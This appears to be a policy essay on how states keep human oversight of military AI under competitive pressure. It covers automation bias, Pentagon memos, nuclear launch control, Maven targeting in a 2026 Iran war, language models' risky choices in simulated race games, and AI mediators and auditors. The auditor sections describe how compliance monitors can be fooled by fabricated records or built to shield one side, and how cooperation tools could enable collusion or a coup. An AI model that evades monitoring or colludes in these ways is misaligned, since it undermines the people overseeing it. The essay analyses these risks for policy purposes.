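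In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct; when the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Human review can therefore introduce mistakes as well as catch them. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's computer had correctly identified as civilian.

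The difference between the groups may come from training, but the cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice. The cadets were students taking a survey, and they faced no enemy who might act first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As AI improves, officials may therefore miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

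All of this evidence can be explained without competition between countries. If officials fail to check AI because they are busy or poorly trained, their government can correct the problem without other countries taking part.

### Evidence that rivals cause the problem

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure comes from the US military. In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and set up a board to waive requirements not set by law. He also wanted the military to be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release.

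Hegseth gave competition as his reason for wanting fewer checks, but he did not name a country that had dropped its own. He may have wanted fewer checks even without competition. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also promised a "wartime approach" to people who block progress.

Later in the year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the principles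 had filled only three of its ten posts. But some projects were at an early stage, and the survey cannot show whether officials followed the principles more closely before the memo.

Similar pressure can arise without a foreign rival, and an international agreement would do little about it. An internal watchdog at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, found that leaders' emphasis on "reducing barriers to innovation" had influenced their oversight of AI chat tools. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that leaders put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical.

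Experimental evidence partly supports the competitive explanation. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* responded to their opponent's last move and made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk of losing everything was 60 or 90 percent. But every participant had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much safer their choices would have been without one.

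### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding was not a treaty and had no inspections or penalties. It covered two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Human control over nuclear launches could last even if only one state wanted to keep it. A state whose AI launched missiles because of a false alarm would probably face nuclear retaliation, so it has a strong reason to keep a human in control whatever its rivals do. If some of its weapons are on submarines that would survive an attack, it also gains little by responding a few minutes sooner. In the terms of the earlier table, *g* is small and human review is very valuable.

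A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders before anyone can order a response might automate that response because a rival has shortened the time available. Two participants, the United States and China, would not be enough to prevent this, because the United States also has to consider Russia. If Russia automated its launch decisions and the United States followed, China would face an automated rival even though it had kept its own promise. India would then have to consider China, and Pakistan would have to consider India. Under this kind of pressure, the standard would last only if all the states in the chain kept it.

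All nine nuclear states would have to take part to prevent the harm, since a mistaken launch by any one of them could start a war. The understanding between Biden and Xi therefore protects against only part of the danger, even if both countries fully honor it.

It is also unclear what counts as human control. A president who has ten minutes to respond and relies on an AI system's assessment of an incoming attack still makes the decision, but that control may mean little if the assessment is wrong and nobody has time to check it. Banning AI from the launch decision is easier than agreeing how a government may use it in the warning systems that inform the decision. Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 on human involvement in military AI decisions, which would cover much more than nuclear weapons.

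### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively, which combines military data and uses AI to help identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days reached commanders in minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn and colleagues. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

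That averages one target every 86 seconds, but actual review times could have differed because many people can work at once and they may have chosen some targets before the war. Maven allows far fewer people to do the work. Before 2026, 20 people in a US Army unit used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the smaller group handled as many targets, each person would be responsible for 100 times as many.

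Much less is public about how people reviewed the targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Early accounts of such cases can be wrong. Kahn and colleagues believe reporters were wrong to write that people had only seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

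The war provides strong evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but it is weak evidence of a race to the bottom because nobody has shown that the United States reviewed targets less carefully in response to Iran or anyone else. The United States had a large military advantage and could probably have kept a stricter standard even if other countries did not. A few more hours of checking might have let some mobile launchers escape, but the military could have checked a fixed building, such as a school, with little military disadvantage.

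In a war between equally strong states, the oversight standard might hold only if both keep it. If each could destroy the other's launchers by acting first, the more careful side could lose its weapons while still deciding whether to use them. Other countries' participation would matter less during the war, although armies also prepare in peacetime for the rivals they expect to face.

Each state that reviews its targets properly prevents some wrongful strikes and saves lives even if no other state does, so this benefit does not require a minimum number of participants. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The number of lives this saves depends on which of those countries fight wars and whether they follow the declaration.

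### Language models in race games

Governments may also ask AI for advice on whether to race. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the August 2026 study of simulated AI races, compared language models with people who had played the same two-player game. In each round, an unsafe move earns more than a safe one and advances the player 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

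The player in front then wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. If the maximum risk is 60 percent and half of the winner's moves were unsafe, the winner has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The researchers used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

The table shows how often each player chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds. It covers 340 people and 60 records of play for each model.

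| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied widely around their average, with some hardly ever making an unsafe move and others nearly always making one. Records from the same model were usually much more alike. When all the records were sorted into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in every pattern, but Claude Opus 5 appeared in only two. It nearly always chose the unsafe move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

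In races with three to five players, the researchers tested only two of the models and had no human results for comparison.

| Players in the race | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Adding players had no consistent effect. The choice of model mattered much more, although both models came from OpenAI. The results can't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

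The wording of the instructions mattered even more than the number of players. The researchers described the executive each model was playing as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that describes itself as bold when it asks a model for advice may therefore get bolder advice. Human players' own attitudes to risk, measured before they played, had almost no relation to their choices.

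Models may also choose moves without understanding the game. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the race. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence about them. None of the models was advising a government, so their rates of unsafe play do not predict what they would recommend about a real arms race.

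### If many governments take the same advice

The similarity of the advice each model gives could still matter. Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to keep a standard for human review, and each has a 50 percent chance of keeping it. If they take separate advice, the number that keep it will usually be between three and seven. If they all follow the same model, either all ten keep it or none do.

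| Governments that must keep the standard | Chance of success with separate advice | Chance of success with the same advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Governments that take advice from the same AI model are more likely to make the same choice. This helps when nearly all of them must be careful, but it hurts when a few would be enough, because a single error in the model could make every government careless at once. For the nuclear standard, shared advice would raise both the chance of covering all nine states and the chance of covering none.

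Similar advice can also keep anyone from going first, as in Macy and Evtushenko's group where everyone waits for one other person to act. AlgorithmWatch describes a related risk within a single government, where officials who ask a chatbot similar questions may mistake its repeated answers for a consensus.

Governments could reduce these risks by consulting several models and varying details in the question that should not affect the answer, such as the minister's name. They would then have to decide what to do when the answers differ, which brings back some of the human work the AI was supposed to save.

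### Using AI to find a deal

AI could also make careful decisions easier by helping governments agree. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several tools that might do this.

In its sketch of automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates communicate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive private information without passing it on. The mediator looks for a deal that all parties would accept, and the delegates take it back to the parties they represent.

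Such a mediator might be most useful for getting a group past its tipping point. In Kaminski's example of ten people with different thresholds, only one acted, although nine would have kept going if they had all started together. If these were ten governments, each might be unwilling to admit how many others it was waiting for. A mediator that knew all ten thresholds could propose an agreement that takes effect for the nine at once, so none of them would have to go first, even though the tipping point would stay the same.

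A mediator could also lower the viability threshold by finding less burdensome terms. In the ten-country treaty example, reducing the cost of restraint from 5 to 3.5 would lower the threshold from three members to two. But the stable treaty would also shrink, because two members would continue the treaty without the third. Less burdensome terms make a large treaty easier to maintain, since the gain from leaving falls from 3 to 1.5, but they don't make outsiders join.

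The mediator also depends on what the parties tell it. Suppose pausing a project would cost one country 3, and another would pay up to 5 for the pause. Any payment between 3 and 5 would benefit both. But if the first country claims a cost of 6, hoping for a larger payment, the mediator finds no deal. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove every reason to lie without giving up some good deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a version of this in 1983, for a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves.

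The best-known test of AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, which Forethought cites as an early version of its simplest tool for group discussions. The system collects people's opinions on a political question, writes a statement that the group might support, and revises it in response to their criticism. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

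That is a modest advantage, and the task was much easier than negotiating a treaty because the participants had no secrets to protect and gave up nothing by agreeing. Research on AI agents that don't trust each other is at an earlier stage. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project for the UK research agency ARIA on whether such agents can negotiate contracts and keep them.

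### Settling disputes and checking compliance

Countries may stay out of an agreement because they expect costly disputes about who has broken it. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, the parties agree in advance to let an AI system settle disputes. The system collects evidence from each side in private, explains its decision and can carry out the penalty automatically. A party that disagrees can pay for a more thorough review and eventually bring in people.

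In the coverage model, making decisions fairer by reducing the chance of a mistaken penalty from 6 percent to 1 percent would lower the tipping point from 36 percent coverage to 27 percent.

A treaty could also penalize exit automatically. Each country in the ten-country treaty could deposit slightly more than the 3 it would gain by leaving, and lose the deposit if it left. An automatic penalty is a stronger threat than one the other members must decide to carry out. But a government would have to put the money beyond its own reach, and Forethought thinks that today's AI systems are not verifiably neutral enough for the full version of this idea. They are also poor at weighing conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world.

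Confidential monitoring addresses secret cheating. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to prove to an American rival that it has paused, without revealing how its models work. The two companies would hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all of the Chinese company's data, report its conclusions to both sides and then delete the data from its servers. It would also report whether it had enough access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

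This would let a smaller group succeed. In the undercutting example with ten developers, a group needs six signatories if it expects two of them to cheat secretly, but only four if it can prevent cheating. Faster detection would also help companies slow down together when the danger is only moderate, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Monitoring doesn't lower the level of participation needed. If one unmonitored developer can cause a disaster, better information about the others won't prevent it. Monitoring can only show how much of the promised coverage is real.

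The auditor would have to be very reliable. Suppose it catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest members. If one of ten members cheats, the auditor will make 0.9 correct accusations and 0.45 false ones on average, so a third of its accusations will be false. A cheat could also fabricate convincing records. Forethought considers monitoring harder to build than most of the other tools and suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

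A related tool could help monitor governments' own use of AI. Forethought describes systems that compare an institution's public claims with its internal records. If a ministry claimed that officials reviewed every AI recommendation, such a system could check whether they had opened the files and how often they had changed the result, but it would be much harder to tell whether they had thought about the answer.

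### Trusting the tool

Forethought warns that tools for cooperation could also help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plan a coup. A private channel that lets developers verify a joint pause could also let them verify a secret agreement to raise prices. Regulators could ask to see the companies' agreements, but the more outsiders can see, the less the companies will be willing to share.

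Forethought also expects wealthy users to benefit first and diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses. Companies might then become better at working together before governments become better at overseeing them.

Every party whose participation matters has to trust an AI mediator for it to be useful. If China distrusts a mediator built on an American model, that could prevent a deal even if the mediator is fair. The distrust would be reasonable, because whoever controlled the mediator could learn how much each side was willing to concede. Forethought writes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist.

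Each side could bring its own AI auditor, and an accusation could count only if both auditors agreed. If each auditor catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest members, and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 81 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 0.25 percent of honest members. But a government could build an auditor that never accused its own side, which would give it a veto. If one accusation were enough, a government could build an auditor that always accused its rival. If both auditors were built from similar models, they might also make the same mistakes.

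Forethought recommends practising with AI on low-stakes disputes. The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents could provide some. Each government could have its own AI system judge whether a past, public event met their shared definition of an incident, and officials could compare the answers before trusting either system with secret information.
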